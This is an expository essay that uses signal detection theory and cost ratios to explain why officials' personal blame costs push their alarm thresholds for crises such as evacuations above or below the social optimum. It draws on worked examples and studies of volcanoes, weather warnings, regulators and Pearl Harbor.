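# How personal blame costs move officials' alarm thresholds away from the social optimum

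## Two errors, two sets of costs and two thresholds

Many jobs in government, medicine and industry carry a duty to raise an alarm, such as notifying an authority of an outbreak or advising a town to evacuate. The person responsible seldom knows for certain whether the danger is real, and can err by staying silent before a real crisis or by raising the alarm when no crisis is coming. Decision theorists have a simple rule for how probable a crisis must be before an alarm is worthwhile, based on how much society loses from each error. But each error also costs the official something, in career, reputation or lawsuits, and the ratio between these private costs may differ from the ratio between the public ones. When the ratios differ, an official who attends to the private costs will raise the alarm too late or too readily for the public good.

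In September 1999, as Hurricane Floyd approached southeastern Florida, the National Hurricane Center told the mayor of Miami that the storm would turn north and miss the city. When Floyd came within 100 miles of the coast, the mayor, who was on the telephone with the head of the centre, called a partial evacuation. Floyd then turned north and came ashore in North Carolina. Shapira, in *Cost of errors of omission and errors of commission in risk management*, thinks most rational people would have made the same decision. Even so, some people who bear the cost of a needless evacuation turn against the official afterwards, and after similar episodes in western Florida they demanded compensation. Shapira says local officials act on the forecast, the likely damage and "their own incentives and penalties".

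The mayor's error was a false alarm, which is an alarm raised when there is no crisis. If the mayor had kept quiet and Floyd had struck Miami, the error would have been a miss, which is a crisis for which nobody raised the alarm. How often an official makes each error depends on the base rate (how often the crisis occurs among the situations the official has to judge), detection skill (how well the available evidence separates real crises from harmless situations), and how much evidence the official demands before acting.

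### Evidence, skill and the cutoff

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can detect a signal from how much evidence they demand before reporting one. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists soon adopted it to study perception. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps and sees a vague outline ahead. The theory combines these clues into one number, the strength of the evidence. That number varies from night to night even when the street is empty, because the fog, the sounds and the person's nerves vary.

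Suppose an official records how strong the evidence looked on every occasion when nothing was wrong. In the standard version of the theory, these readings form a bell curve. Readings from real crises form another bell curve of the same width, further to the right because real crises tend to produce stronger evidence. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ (read "d prime"), the usual measure of detection skill. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide, and the evidence can't help the official tell a crisis from a non-crisis. At ordinary values the curves overlap, so a middling reading could have come from either. The official has to pick a cutoff and raise the alarm whenever the reading exceeds it.

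Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate this with a d′ of 2, where the harmless curve peaks at 0 and the crisis curve at 2. With the cutoff at 0.5, the official catches 93.32% of the crises but also raises the alarm in 30.85% of the harmless situations. Moving the cutoff up to 1.5 reduces false alarms to about 7% of harmless situations, but the official then catches only 69% of the crises. At 2.5 the false-alarm rate is 0.6%, and the official misses more than two crises in three. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the only way to catch more crises while raising fewer false alarms is to reduce the overlap between the curves. Engineers plot the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff to get a receiver operating characteristic curve. The official's skill determines the shape of this curve, and changing the cutoff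 moves the official along it.

A cutoff on the evidence implies a threshold for the probability of a crisis. In Stanislaw and Todorov's figure, a reading of exactly 0.5 is 0.37 times as likely in a crisis as in a harmless situation, which is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at that point. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a crisis after the reading are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If 1 situation in 100 is a real crisis, the odds before the reading are 1 to 99, and a reading of 0.5 makes the probability of a crisis just under 0.4%. An official whose cutoff is 0.5 is therefore, in effect, willing to raise the alarm at that probability. The lowest probability at which someone raises the alarm is their alarm threshold. Officials with a high threshold raise fewer alarms and raise them later.

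### The threshold that serves the public

To find the best threshold, let p be the probability of a crisis in the light of the evidence. Let M be society's net loss from a miss: how much worse off society is if the official stays silent before a real crisis than if the official raises the alarm. Let F be the net loss from a false alarm, again compared with the right decision, which in that case is silence. The expected loss from silence is pM. The expected loss from an alarm is (1 − p)F. The alarm is the better choice when

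pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p/(1 − p) > F/M.

Write R_S for M/F, the social cost ratio. The odds of a crisis must then exceed 1 to R_S, which is the same as saying that its probability must exceed

1/(1 + R_S).

The socially optimal threshold depends on how much society loses from each error. If society loses equally from either, the official should act once a crisis is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the official should act once the probability of a crisis reaches 10%.

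The threshold 1/(1 + R_S) is equivalent to a rule weather forecasters have long used. Acting costs C whether or not the danger materialises, and inaction costs L if it does. If acting averts the whole loss, one should act when p exceeds C/L. More often acting averts only a share of the loss, e, and the threshold becomes C/(eL). The same threshold follows from M and F. In a real crisis, silence costs L and an alarm costs C plus the loss it fails to avert, (1 − e)L, so M = L − C − (1 − e)L = eL − C. A false alarm wastes C, so F = C. Hence R_S = (eL − C)/C, so 1 + R_S = eL/C and 1/(1 + R_S) = C/(eL). If eL is smaller than C, an alarm costs more than it saves even when the crisis is certain, so it is never justified.

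These costs need to be net. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) criticizes a cost table that came with a well-known dataset of German bank loans. The table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank keeps the same money in both cases. The entries were measured from different baselines. The same mistake with alarms would be to count a disaster's whole death toll as the cost of an official's silence when an alarm would have saved a tenth of the victims.

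Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, applied this reasoning to volcanoes, and Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, calculated the threshold for Vesuvius. They put the social and economic cost of a three-month evacuation at about 8,000 euros a person. They based the value of a life on a public scheme that offered families 30,000 euros, or roughly 8,600 euros a person, to move out of the danger zone, where the long-run chance of dying in an eruption was about 1%. That implies about 860,000 euros per life saved, and Marzocchi and Woo took 800,000 as a minimum. Evacuating one person therefore costs about 1% of the value of one life. They estimated that evacuation would save the lives of about a tenth of the residents if the eruption came, so the threshold is 0.01/0.10, or 10%, and R_S is 9. For small areas in the path of the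 flow at Campi Flegrei, the volcanic field near Naples, they assumed that evacuation would save the life of every resident, and the threshold fell to 1%.

Such figures have wide margins of error. Wild et al. (2023) applied the rule to the volcanic field under Auckland and used four thresholds, because the answer changes with the length of the evacuation and the value placed on a life. They also list costs that the formula leaves out or that analysts tend to omit, including the stress of displacement and the damage to industries that lose their staff. The algebra holds even if one disputes the inputs, and it also appears in other fields. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a formula by Pauker and Kassirer under which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a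 sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

When misses are much worse than false alarms, a well-placed threshold produces many false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, defend the shepherd boy on this ground. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth 10 dollars, a false alarm costs 60 dollars, while a wolf that takes three sheep worth 200 dollars each does 600 dollars of damage. The boy should therefore shout whenever the probability of a wolf is at least 10%, and as many as nine in ten of his shouts could be false through no fault of his. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, describes a walker who sees the grass move and can either cross it or make a long detour. By the same arithmetic, the walker treats most harmless rustles as snakes, and evolutionary psychologists have used this reasoning to explain why people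 lean toward the less harmful mistake.

Roulston and Smith also identify the rule's main weakness, which is that people stop responding to warnings after false alarms. In one version of their model, the share of people who comply with a warning rises with the threshold for issuing it. Even when protection costs almost nothing, the best threshold in that version is about 58%. Lost credibility is therefore a social cost of a false alarm, and any estimate of R_S has to include it in F. Its size depends on how people respond to false alarms, which Roulston and Smith describe as poorly understood.

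### The same formula with the official's own costs

The same derivation applies when M and F are the official's own losses from a miss and from a false alarm, through damage to career or reputation and legal trouble. Their ratio, M/F, is then the personal cost ratio, R_P, and the threshold that minimises the official's expected cost is the personal threshold, 1/(1 + R_P).

Marzocchi and Woo describe this effect among volcanologists, some of whom tended to call for an evacuation in simulated crises near Naples and Auckland only once an eruption was fairly probable. They write that such caution may be the best strategy for the scientist, since nobody wants to be accused of causing a false alarm without full evidence, but that it is "far from optimal for those at risk". A scientist will think a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and ash that causes many volcanic deaths,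 is too low to justify evacuating a city, while a resident may find it intolerable. A volcanologist who waited for even odds at Vesuvius would be behaving as if R_P were 1, although the social ratio is 9.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. Elkan shows that multiplying every entry in a cost table by the same positive number leaves every optimal decision unchanged, and that a two-by-two table has only one quantity that can vary in a way that affects decisions. Suppose a minister doubles the penalties for both missing a crisis and raising a false alarm. M and F both double, so R_P and the personal threshold stay the same. Harsh penalties can therefore coexist with good decisions, while mild penalties can lead to bad ones if they are lopsided.

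The threshold gap is R_S/R_P, the odds at the official's personal threshold divided by the odds at the socially optimal one. A gap above 1 means the official raises alarms too late, and a gap below 1 means too readily. Odds are the better scale here because a given gap in odds changes the evidence an official demands by the same amount at any base rate. Landy's formula for the best cutoff is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β is the likelihood ratio the evidence must reach, so a gap of G moves the cutoff by ln(G)/d′ standard deviations.

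### A worked example

Suppose a danger is real in 1% of the situations an official reviews, the evidence has a d′ of 2, and a miss costs society 200 times as much as a false alarm. For the official personally, a miss costs only 5 times as much as a false alarm. The socially optimal threshold is then a 1/201 probability of danger, or about 0.5%, and the official's personal threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%.

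The odds of a crisis before any evidence are 1 to 99, so β is 99 divided by the cost ratio. For society, β is 99/200, or 0.495. Because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, the official should raise the alarm even on evidence twice as likely in a harmless situation as in a crisis. Under the official's personal costs, β is 99/5, or 19.8, so the evidence must be about twenty times as likely in a crisis as in a harmless situation. The cutoff, 1 + ln(β)/2, is 0.65 for society and 2.49 for the official. The table adds an official with the opposite problem, whose personal ratio is 2,000 because a miss would mean ruin and a false alarm would do little harm.

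| | Society's ratio | Official who fears false alarms | Official who fears misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | 200 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.05% |
| Cutoff on the evidence | 0.65 | 2.49 | −0.50 |
| Crises caught | 91% | 31% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 26% | 0.6% | 69% |
| Expected social loss per situation, in false alarms | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.70 |
| Threshold gap (R_S/R_P) | 1 | 40 | 0.1 |

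The expected loss is the 1% base rate times the share of crises missed times 200, plus the remaining 99% times the false-alarm rate. At society's ratio, this is 0.01 × 0.088 × 200 + 0.99 × 0.258 = 0.43.

In 10,000 such situations, 100 of them real crises, an official at the socially optimal threshold misses about 9 crises and raises about 2,560 false alarms. The official who fears false alarms raises only about 63 of them but misses 69 crises. Society's loss is then more than three times as large as at the optimal threshold, and larger than if the official ignored the evidence and always raised the alarm (a loss of 0.99 per situation). The official who fears missing a crisis misses fewer than one but raises nearly 6,900 false alarms.

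The share of alarms that turn out to be false is a poor measure of how well an official is doing. It is 97% for the official at the optimal threshold and 67% for the one who stays silent too often, so a newspaper that judged them by false alarms would favor the second.

Better evidence reduces the extra loss to society. When the official's personal ratio is 5, the loss is about 0.15 above the optimum at a d′ of 4, compared with 0.95 above it in the example. At a d′ of 1 the extra loss is almost 1.2, and that official hardly ever raises the alarm.

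### Good faith and poor evidence

The threshold gap comes from incentives, and it can arise even when officials are neither selfish nor dishonest, because people can absorb incentives as professional standards without noticing. Marzocchi and Woo recall that after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, scientists could say in their defence that their training makes them want to be sure before they give an opinion in public. Someone who sincerely believes this still has a high threshold. Officials do not always follow their incentives, however. During the unrest at Tungurahua in Ecuador in 1999, the volcanologists preferred to give an early alert, even if it somewhat damaged their credibility.

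The claim that doubling all the blame changes nothing needs a qualification, because most officials presumably care about both sets of costs. Suppose an official in the worked example gives full weight to the public's losses, 200 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and adds personal losses of 5 and 1. The combined ratio is 205/2 and the threshold is just under 1%. If a reform makes both personal penalties ten times as heavy, the ratio falls to 250/11 and the threshold rises to about 4%. Increasing both penalties in proportion leaves the personal threshold unchanged, but it moves the threshold of an official who weighs both sets of costs closer to the personal one.

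People also adjust their thresholds less than the formula requires. Landy reviews many experiments in which participants who face unequal costs or rare signals move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough, as do Meyer and Kuchar (2020) in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. Researchers call this conservatism, or "sluggish beta". It suggests that a fortyfold gap in incentives will produce a smaller gap in behaviour, and that an official whose costs exactly match society's may still act at the wrong threshold.

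Low detection skill is even easier to mistake for a bad threshold. If d′ falls from 2 to 1 for the official at the optimal threshold of 0.5%, the false-alarm rate rises from 26% to 58%. The official now looks too quick to raise the alarm, despite still acting at the right probability. If a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the same loss of skill makes an official at the optimal threshold look too reluctant instead, since the share of crises caught falls from 58% to 14%. As the evidence gets weaker, the best policy moves toward what would be best with no evidence at all, which is always raising the alarm when R_S is 200 and never raising it when R_S is 20.

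With both error rates, one can separate the two explanations. In Landy's example, an observer detects 47 of 60 signals and gives false alarms on 21 of 60 blanks. Converting the two rates to standard-deviation units and subtracting gives a d′ of 1.17, and the false-alarm rate alone places the cutoff at 0.39, a little below the neutral point halfway between the curves. The same can be done for an official only if someone has counted the harmless situations as well as the crises, and an investigation that starts from one disaster has no such count. Marzocchi and Woo propose that authorities keep an audit trail of the probabilities and costs behind each decision, so that an inquiry after a false alarm can follow the reasoning. This would help here too, because it would record the official's threshold before anyone knew the outcome.

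## When personal costs put the threshold too high or too low

The same official can be too slow to raise the alarm about one danger and too quick about another. This depends largely on whether the blame for a miss grows with the size of the disaster, and on which mistakes other people notice and how soon. Economists who study careers and reputations have explained why some mistakes attract blame and others don't. Some thresholds are high for reasons other than blame, since people may stop acting on alarms if an official raises too many.

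### A person can lose a job only once

An official can lose only so much from a disaster, while society's losses can grow almost without limit. An official can lose a job, a pension and a reputation only once, whether the missed crisis killed ten people or ten thousand. Suppose that any serious miss harms an official ten times as much as a false alarm does. R_P is then 10 and the personal threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, for every danger. Suppose also that a false alarm always costs society $100 million. The table shows three dangers that differ only in what society loses from a miss.

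| Society's net loss from a miss | R_S | Socially optimal threshold | Official's threshold | Threshold gap | The official is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2 | 33% | 9.1% | 0.2 | too eager |
| $1 billion | 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1 | right |
| $100 billion | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 100 | too reluctant |

If the $100 billion disaster has a 5% probability, the expected cost to society is $5 billion for silence and $95 million for an alarm, but the official stays silent. If the $200 million disaster has a 20% probability, the expected cost is $40 million for silence and $80 million for an alarm, but the official raises the alarm.

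The prediction that officials are too eager to warn about small disasters assumes that missing a $200 million disaster ruins an official as thoroughly as missing a $100 billion one. Blame might instead rise in proportion to the loss until the official has nothing left to lose. If that point came at $1 billion, R_P would equal R_S for every smaller disaster. Above $1 billion they would diverge, differing by a factor of 5 for a $5 billion disaster and 100 for a $100 billion one. The prediction that officials are too reluctant to warn about the largest disasters is therefore more robust, since it requires only that blame has a limit.

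Blame for false alarms is also limited. An official who would lose the job after either a false alarm or a missed disaster has an R_P of 1, and waits to raise the alarm until a disaster is as likely as not. Conscience may reduce these effects, because most people would feel worse about ten thousand deaths than about ten, though probably not a thousand times worse.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

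An official suffers for a mistake only if somebody notices it and connects it with the official. Let B_F be the blame for a false alarm and f the chance that it falls on the official, and let B_M and m be the same quantities for a miss. An alarm that works can also look like a mistake. If a health officer closes a contaminated well and nobody falls ill, the residents may conclude that the water was fine. Let g be the chance that the official gets blamed for a false alarm when the alarm was justified.

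When the probability of a crisis is p, silence costs the official pmB_M on average. An alarm costs (1 − p)fB_F for the case in which there is no crisis, plus pgB_F for the case in which there is one and the alarm averts it too well. The official therefore raises the alarm when

pmB_M > (1 − p)fB_F + pgB_F.

Moving the terms in p to the left gives p(fB_F + mB_M − gB_F) > fB_F, so the personal threshold is

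p = fB_F/(fB_F + mB_M − gB_F).

Suppose the blame for a false alarm (B_F) is 1 and the blame for a miss (B_M) is 5. If people noticed every error and never mistook a successful alarm for a false one, the official's threshold would be 1/6, or 16.7%. If the official is blamed for 80% of false alarms but only 50% of misses, the threshold rises to 24%. If 60% of successful alarms also look false, it rises to about 30%. The blame for each error is the same in all three cases, but the effective R_P falls from 5 in the first to about 2.4 in the third.

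If mB_M is no larger than gB_F, the official never gains by raising the alarm, even when the crisis is certain. With the figures above, this happens when m is 12% or lower. If m is 10%, an official who knows the crisis is coming expects blame of 0.5 for staying silent and 0.6 for averting it. A slow chemical leak might be such a case if the illnesses appear years later among people who have moved away.

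Visibility can also push the threshold down. People who send confidential reports to a regulator may never hear again about those that come to nothing, while an unreported case that turns into a scandal is easy to trace to them. If f is 0.05, m is 0.9 and g is 0, the threshold is about 1%. This leads to defensive reporting, or raising an alarm mainly to protect oneself. The economist Előd Takáts has modelled it among banks that face fines for failing to report suspicious payments. Psychologists can measure B_F and B_M by asking people how much blame each error deserves. But f, m and g vary with the danger, so one official can have several personal thresholds.

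### Short terms, shared decisions and disasters with no survivors to assign blame

People usually learn within days or weeks that an evacuation was needless, but a neglected danger may take years to cause harm, and by then the official may have left. Suppose an official is blamed 20 times as heavily for a miss as for a false alarm, but only if the harm appears while the official is still in office. If an ignored danger has a 10% chance of causing harm each year, an official with two years left has a 19% chance of still being in office when it does. The effective R_P is then 3.8 and the threshold is 21%. With six years left, the chance is 47% and the threshold is just under 10%. An official who would be blamed whenever the harm appeared would have a threshold of 4.8%.

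The effect of sharing a decision depends on how the blame is divided. Suppose a miss costs a lone official 10 and a false alarm costs 1. If five people with the same evidence all kept quiet, each might take a fifth of the blame for the miss, but anyone who spoke up would take all the blame for a false alarm. Each person's R_P would then be 2 instead of 10, and the threshold would rise from 9.1% to 33%. With ten people it would be 50%, and higher still if each expected someone else to speak. A committee that issues alarms in its own name spreads both kinds of blame, so its members' thresholds stay at 9.1%.

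The rules for approving an alarm also affect an organisation's threshold. Imagine five officials who see the same evidence and have thresholds of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. If any one of them can raise the alarm alone, it goes out at 2%. If all five have to sign, it goes out at 50%. Adding a level of approval can therefore raise the organisation's threshold but never lower it, and letting more people raise the alarm alone has the opposite effect.

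After the very worst disasters, there may be no courts, newspapers or voters left to blame anyone. If the official in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that a disaster would leave nobody to assign blame, the expected blame for missing it falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold rises to 16.7%. At 90% the threshold is 50%, and at 99% it is 91%. R_S is highest for these same disasters, so the socially optimal threshold falls as the official's rises. The official might die too, which is a strong private reason to act if an alarm would improve the chance of survival. But this adds only the official's own life, or their family's lives, to the private cost of missing the disaster.

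### Blame for what was on record

After a disaster, investigators ask what the official knew. An official who ignored a written warning can expect much harsher treatment than one who had none on file. This lowers the alarm threshold of an official who already has a warning, but it also gives officials a reason not to look for warnings.

Suppose a danger is real in 5% of cases. An official receives 1 unit of blame for a false alarm, 1 for a miss with no warning on file, and 10 for a miss after a warning. An inspection would find a warning sign in 90% of the real cases and 20% of the harmless ones. An official who does not inspect would raise the alarm only if the probability of danger were above 50%, so they stay silent and their expected blame is 0.05. An official who inspects finds a warning sign 23.5% of the time. The probability of danger is then 19%, which is above the 9.1% threshold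 that applies once a warning is on file, so they raise the alarm. Across all cases, inspecting leads to a false alarm 19% of the time and a miss after a clean inspection 0.5% of the time, so the expected blame is 0.195, roughly four times what it is without inspecting.

If a miss is 50 times as harmful to society as a false alarm, the expected loss is 2.5 without the inspection and 0.44 with it. The inspection would prevent more than four-fifths of the loss, but the official is personally better off avoiding it. A review of only how the official responds to warnings would miss this problem, because an official with a 19% probability on file raises the alarm, as the public would want. In this example, the official does better by inspecting once the blame for a miss without an inspection exceeds 3.9, about two-fifths of the blame for ignoring a warning. A legal duty to inspect can raise the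 blame this far if investigators treat a failure to inspect as a serious fault in itself.

### Why critics notice some mistakes and not others

The chances of blame in the examples above were assumed. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, explains why the two mistakes may carry different chances of blame even when supervisors are sensible and the penalty for both is the same.

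In the model, an official decides whether to grant or refuse a client something such as a benefit or a permit. Granting is the right decision half the time, and wrongly granting does society as much harm as wrongly refusing. The official judges correctly with probability q, which depends on effort. The client knows the right answer but wants the grant either way. A supervisor can find out the truth only through a costly investigation, and if it uncovers a mistake the official receives a fixed penalty, which Prendergast suggests thinking of as losing the job. Clients complain when they are wrongly refused but not when their request is wrongly granted, so supervisors have little to guide them to wrongful grants.

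An official who believes that refusal is right will refuse only if

(1 − q) × (chance of an investigation after a complaint) ≤ q × (chance of an investigation after a grant).

Suppose q is 80% and the supervisor's costs rise with the square of the chance of investigating, as in one of Prendergast's examples. The supervisor would then like to investigate every complaint and a fifth of the grants. An official who thinks refusal is right has a 20% chance of a penalty after refusing and a 16% chance after granting, and so grants the request. With these costs, the condition fails for every official who ever makes mistakes. In the visibility formula, f is 1, m is 0.2 and the two kinds of blame are equal, so the official refuses only when at least 83% sure that refusal is right, compared with a socially optimal threshold of 50%.

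Someone who issues alarms is in much the same position when those who lose money from an alarm know it and are well organised, as hotel owners or airlines may be, while the people in danger do not know that they are. Prendergast finds that the supervisor's best response is to ignore some justified complaints and check more of the decisions that drew none. In an example in which effort is almost no burden to the official, supervisors initially investigate complaints 30% less often than they otherwise would. Letting officials take longer over decisions also helps, because they worry less about complaints when they are surer they are right. But delaying an alarm uses up time in which people could have escaped.

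Prendergast's evidence comes from the Los Angeles Police Department, which began to investigate complaints against officers much more seriously in 1998. In the next few years it suspended or fired more than 10% of its officers, compared with an annual rate of less than 0.05% before. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half. The timing fits the model, but this is a before-and-after comparison in one city, and arrests may have fallen partly for other reasons.

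Prendergast limits the model to cases in which the people harmed by leniency don't know about it or are too scattered to object. Victims of a missed hurricane warning know about the failure, so the model suits dangers whose harm is hard to trace. It also assumes that wrong approvals and wrong refusals are about equally harmful. Where a wrong refusal would be far worse, Prendergast notes that it may be better to let the client decide, as with an emergency telephone line, where callers can expect a police officer or firefighter to come.

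### Reputation and selective criticism

Officials may care more about their reputation than about formal penalties. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models a regulator who wants to make the right decision and to have peers and future employers think them able. The regulator can be tough with an electricity company by opening a review that may cut its prices, or generous by doing nothing. Toughness is right if the company's costs are low. Some regulators judge costs better than others, and each knows their own ability. The company knows its true costs and makes it known that it will publicise any tough decision that proves wrong. It keeps quiet about generous decisions, so outsiders never learn whether they were right.

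Suppose able regulators are right 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and observers initially think a regulator is equally likely to be either kind. If both kinds follow the evidence, observers raise the probability that a regulator is able from 50% to 60% after a tough decision that proves right, and lower it to 20% after one that proves wrong. A generous decision leaves it at 50%. A less able regulator who is tough can therefore expect a probability of 44% on average, and would do better to be generous. An able regulator can expect 56%, and so gains on average from being tough.

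Leaver shows that when reputation matters enough, able regulators still follow the evidence, while less able ones sometimes ignore it and are generous. They can't be generous every time, because observers would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, and less able regulators would want to imitate it. The bias towards generosity disappears if the company publicises the quality of all decisions or of none, and reverses if critics publicise only the generous decisions that were wrong. By the same reasoning, officials will be encouraged to stay silent if the press covers false alarms and ignores near misses, and to raise alarms if it looks only for neglected warnings.

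The model gives another reason why short terms matter. Leaver assumes that regulators enjoy having made a good decision for as long as they are in office, and benefit from their reputation in every year afterwards. The weight on reputation relative to the decision is then 1/[(1 + i)^(T+1) − 1], where T is the length of the term and i is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. At a rate of 5%, the weight is 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.5 for a six-year term. In the example above, if a year of satisfaction with a right decision is worth as much as a year in which everyone is certain of the regulator's ability, the less able regulator departs from the evidence when the weight exceeds 3.3. This happens with the four-year term but not with the six-year one.

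Leaver tested this on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states from 1982 to 1990. Reviews were more common where regulators served longer terms, the opposite of what the rival theory of regulatory capture predicts. That theory holds that regulators sell favours to the industry, and that longer terms give corrupt relationships time to develop. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review, and about 12 points for the companies whose costs had fallen most. Each extra year of term was also associated with a saving of around $20 a year on a typical household's electricity.

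A simpler comparison in the same work provides weaker evidence. In the five states that changed their terms, mostly by shortening them, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from 57% to about 25%. The difference between the two falls is significant only at the 10% level, and the records do not consistently show whether the company or the regulator asked for the review. The results are good evidence against capture, but they only indirectly support the idea that fear of criticism held regulators back.

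A further problem arises when observers judge a decision before they know how it turned out. Suppose half of all officials are able and always judge correctly whether there is a crisis, the rest are right three times in four, and 10% of the situations they review are real crises. Able officials raise the alarm in 10% of situations. The others raise it in 30% if they follow their evidence. An observer who sees only an alarm should put the probability that the official is able at 25%, compared with 56% after silence. Officials who doubt their own ability therefore have a reason to ignore a worrying sign, because able officials usually stay silent.

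Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, analyses this kind of conformity and shows that an employer can be worse off for seeing an expert's action, as opposed to its consequences. An expert whose action is seen has an incentive to disregard useful private information and do what people expect of an able expert. The employer then gets worse decisions and finds it harder to tell good experts from poor ones. Prat identifies the condition on the expert's information under which the employer gains by committing not to observe the action. Information about the action and information about its consequences are complementary, so each is more useful when the other is available. With the audit trail that Marzocchi and Woo propose for volcano decisions, an inquiry could read the trail alongside the outcome and get both kinds of information, but publishing each adviser's recommendation on the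 day would encourage conformity.

The threshold gap remains even when observers see the outcomes. In the example, they then give the same credit for a justified alarm as for a justified silence. An official who wants only a reputation for being right therefore has an R_P of 1 and acts once the odds are even, however much worse a miss would be than a false alarm for everyone else.

### When a high threshold is right

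An official may set a high threshold for the public's sake, because people may comply less when warnings are often false, as they do in Roulston and Smith's model. Suppose a fraction q of the public acts on a warning. Protection costs C, an unprotected person loses L if the event occurs, and the event has probability p. The average cost per person is then qC + (1 − q)pL with a warning and pL without one. If q is fixed, it scales the costs and benefits of a warning equally, so the best threshold is still C/L. The fact that many people ignore warnings is therefore not in itself a reason to issue fewer.

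The answer changes if compliance rises with the threshold. In one version of their model, Roulston and Smith set q, the share of people who act on a warning, equal to the threshold, so if forecasters warn at 10%, only 10% of people act. They also assume that every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. When protection costs almost nothing, the share of the total loss that warnings prevent is then t(1 − t²), where t is the threshold. A threshold of 10% prevents about 10% of the loss, while the best threshold, t = 1/√3 or about 58%, prevents 38%. The UK Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high on the ordinary cost-loss calculation, but Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

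A more general version of the model lets the public's tolerance of false alarms vary. If protection costs 1% of the potential loss and people are fairly tolerant, the best threshold is about 30%. Using it instead of 1% cuts the average cost by more than half and, under the model's compliance formula, raises the share of people who act from 40% to 79%. An observer who knew only that protection costs 1% of the loss would calculate a gap of 42 for a forecaster with a 30% threshold and might suspect self-protection. The gap is 1 when the cost of a false alarm includes the lost compliance.

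The argument for a high threshold is weaker for rare events. When the public is very intolerant of false alarms, it responds only to nearly certain forecasts, and there are few of those when the event is rare. A high threshold is still optimal in these cases, but it reduces the average cost by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith think the Met Office's 60% threshold is probably one of them. Lost compliance therefore does little to justify long silences about rare disasters, at least in this model.

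*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) adds a cost of giving the order, such as police and fire crews, which the authority pays whether or not anyone leaves. Suppose this cost is 1, a full evacuation costs the authority another 1, and a full evacuation in a real emergency prevents a loss of 100. If everyone obeys, the authority should order an evacuation when the probability of an emergency is at least 2%. If half obey, the threshold is 3%, and if a tenth obey, it is 11%. If no more than about 1% obey, the order is never worth giving.

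Rigos and colleagues treat evacuees as rational. Evacuees can't see the authority's evidence, so they infer the probability of danger from the order itself and leave only if that probability justifies the trouble. People who would leave at a 10% chance of danger have good reason to ignore orders that imply only a 2% chance. Rigos and colleagues conclude that better detection can prevent much of the waste, because it makes an order more informative.

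Trust also takes time to recover. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated a thousand years of floods in a community whose readiness depends partly on its memory of past floods and partly on its trust in warnings. Each false alarm reduces trust and each correct warning restores some of it. Even when protective action cost nothing, the forecasters had to keep the threshold fairly high to minimise losses. Trust mattered most where levees made floods rare, because people had little recent experience to rely on. The model assumes that false alarms damage trust, but the evidence on that is mixed. Sawada and colleagues cite some research that links false alarms to tornado casualties and other research that finds little or no effect on behaviour.

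These models justify a high threshold for sirens and evacuation orders, which depend on thousands of people being willing to act each time. They are a weaker justification for failing to notify a regulator or wake a minister. A minister can also tire of alarms, but the official can tell the minister the probability as well. Roulston and Smith recommend this for weather forecasts, arguing that anyone who issues a warning without a probability makes hidden assumptions about other people's costs and their patience with false alarms. A forecaster who reports only probabilities doesn't need a threshold, though one who fears blame could still distort them.

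### An analyst who adopts the decision-maker's costs

Some official warning systems rest on the idea that the person who gives the warning should have no preferences of their own. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2015) make this assumption in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, where they model an intelligence analyst who knows and adopts the costs, risk attitude and time preference of the decision-maker (the principal). R_P then equals R_S by construction, provided the principal's costs are also society's.

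One application of the model covers the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. American listening stations had last identified radio signals from the Japanese carriers on November 26. The model divides the Pacific into triangles and estimates, every half day, the probability that the fleet is in each one. Radio silence counts as evidence because US analysts thought a fleet was more likely to be silent in home waters or the open ocean than near the Philippines. As the silence continued, the estimated probability of an attack on Manila Bay fell and that of an attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, rose. But Manila Bay remained a much more likely target, and by December 6 the estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days was only 2.5%. The Office of Naval Intelligence concluded from the same silence that the carriers were still in home waters.

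Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of a missed attack on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert at 0.00001, which corresponds to a probability threshold of roughly 0.001%. They assume that the fleet and its defenders need two days' notice, and that each day's delay in going on alert has some value because American forces were still training and reinforcing. Under these assumptions, the best date for the alert is December 2, five days before the attack, when the probability of an attack on Oahu was too small to show on their graph.

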